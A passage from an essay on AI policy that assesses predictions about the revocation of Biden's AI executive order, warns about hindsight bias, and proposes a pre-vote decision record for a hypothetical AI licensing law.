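| Federal oversight will be minimal in the immediate future (Center for AI Policy) | Partly | In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive was still calling for a law to slow the most advanced AI |

The repeal was the easiest of these to predict, because Trump had promised it. The prediction about export controls was the most clearly wrong, though it would have looked right in May 2025. The Carnegie Endowment's reassurance about the Institute looks too strong, although the Institute still exists under another name.

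A more specific prediction would have left less to argue about. For example, the analyst could have given a 70% chance that on 1 January 2026 a federal office with that task would still be testing unreleased models from at least two leading American developers.

Other analysts who wanted AI safety projects to succeed under Trump expected his presidency to be high-variance, with a mixed effect on their priorities. They may well have been right, but almost any outcome would fit that forecast. They also made a more specific forecast that treaties devoted purely to AI safety were unlikely to succeed under him. The United States had joined no such treaty by late 2026.

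Hyperdimensional's *AI Safety Under Republican Leadership*, an essay in a policy newsletter, argues that Republicans were better placed than Democrats to take major AI risks seriously. Its author says this is not a prediction. The claim would be very hard to check anyway, because it compares Trump's government with a Democratic one that never took office. The essay does claim a very high chance that AI's fastest progress so far would come during Trump's second term. Evidence from 2026 supports that claim, but it doesn't show whether his policies were good.

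Little of what followed can be attributed to the revocation. It didn't cancel the voluntary agreements from August 2024 under which the Institute tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The reported layoffs came during cuts across the federal government. Export controls rest on separate rules. California's legislature passed a bill on powerful models in 2024, while Biden's order was in force, but the governor vetoed it. The state might well have tried again whoever was president.

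Bad news needs the same care. Continued safety reporting might have prevented the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, but the break-in itself isn't evidence that it would have. Biden's order required companies to report test results, but not to fix what they found. A critic who blames the break-in on the order's revocation would therefore have to argue that a report would have revealed the danger and that officials would have acted on it in time.

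The critic would also have to say what he is comparing the revocation with. If Trump had kept the order, the same officials who wanted less regulation would have enforced it, perhaps half-heartedly. If Kamala Harris had won, she might have strengthened it. But a comparison with a Harris presidency measures the effect of the whole election, and the revocation was a small part of that effect.

We can still judge the decision on what people knew in January 2025. Trump revoked the order before his government had decided what would replace it, and its AI Action Plan came out only in July. The Center for AI Policy had already warned in November that a hasty repeal could make safety testing less consistent. In the government's defence, a president can reissue an order in a day if he needs it, and Trump's supporters thought this one was holding back American companies. But the government can't easily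 recover the reports it missed in the meantime. It could have kept the reporting requirement until the plan was ready, at little cost to companies, so the criticism of the timing seems sound. Whether the order was worth keeping for longer depends on how useful the reports would have been, which is still unclear after two years.

### A record to complete before the decision

Most of these arguments would be shorter if the people involved had written down what they expected. The legislature could complete the following record before it votes on the licensing law.

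| Entry | Licensing law with a review clause |
|---|---|
| Decision and alternative | Pass the law this session, or pass no such law and leave companies and other governments free to respond |
| Scenarios and weights | 50%: the law binds worldwide, with a 2–6% risk of catastrophe. 50%: it moves development elsewhere, with a 17–27% risk |
| Overall risk | 10.2% with the law and its clause, 12% with no law |
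| Early sign | A verification agreement with the main rival within a year: 70% likely if the law binds, 20% if it doesn't |
| Best evidence against | Several companies have already asked about building data centres abroad |
| What would count as a mistake | We already had evidence that put the chance of binding below 26%; or there is no agreement after a year and we keep the law anyway |
| What would not count as a mistake | There is no agreement and we repeal the law, which we think is 55% likely; or a catastrophe happens for reasons we couldn't have known |
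| Review | One year after the vote, by a committee that includes opponents of the law |

The record includes evidence against the law because Fischhoff also found that knowing an outcome changes how relevant people think the evidence is. Students who read that the British had won thought it very relevant that British officers had learned caution after some sharp defeats, while students who read that the Gurkhas had won thought this fairly unimportant. If a legislature records only its probabilities, it may later forget why the other result once seemed plausible.

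The entries on mistakes are the hardest to write and probably the most useful. Without them, supporters can blame any bad outcome on luck, while opponents can treat it as proof that the decision was wrong. On the forecaster's figures, the reviewed law stops being worth trying at 26%, so both sides can argue about whether the evidence on the day of the vote was that bad.

There is little direct evidence that such a record improves anyone's judgement, but it takes an afternoon to write and stops people from misremembering their forecasts, as they did after Nixon's trips. The people writing it may be tempted to protect themselves by putting every scenario at 50% and including nothing that could count as a mistake, so an opponent of the law should read the draft and say what is missing.

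The legislature should also ask an outsider to judge the decision on the day of the vote, using only the record. The outsider can't be swayed by a result that hasn't happened yet, and the legislature doesn't have to wait until 2100 for the judgement. When the committee meets a year later, it can start from that judgement and ask whether anything it has learned since was available at the time.
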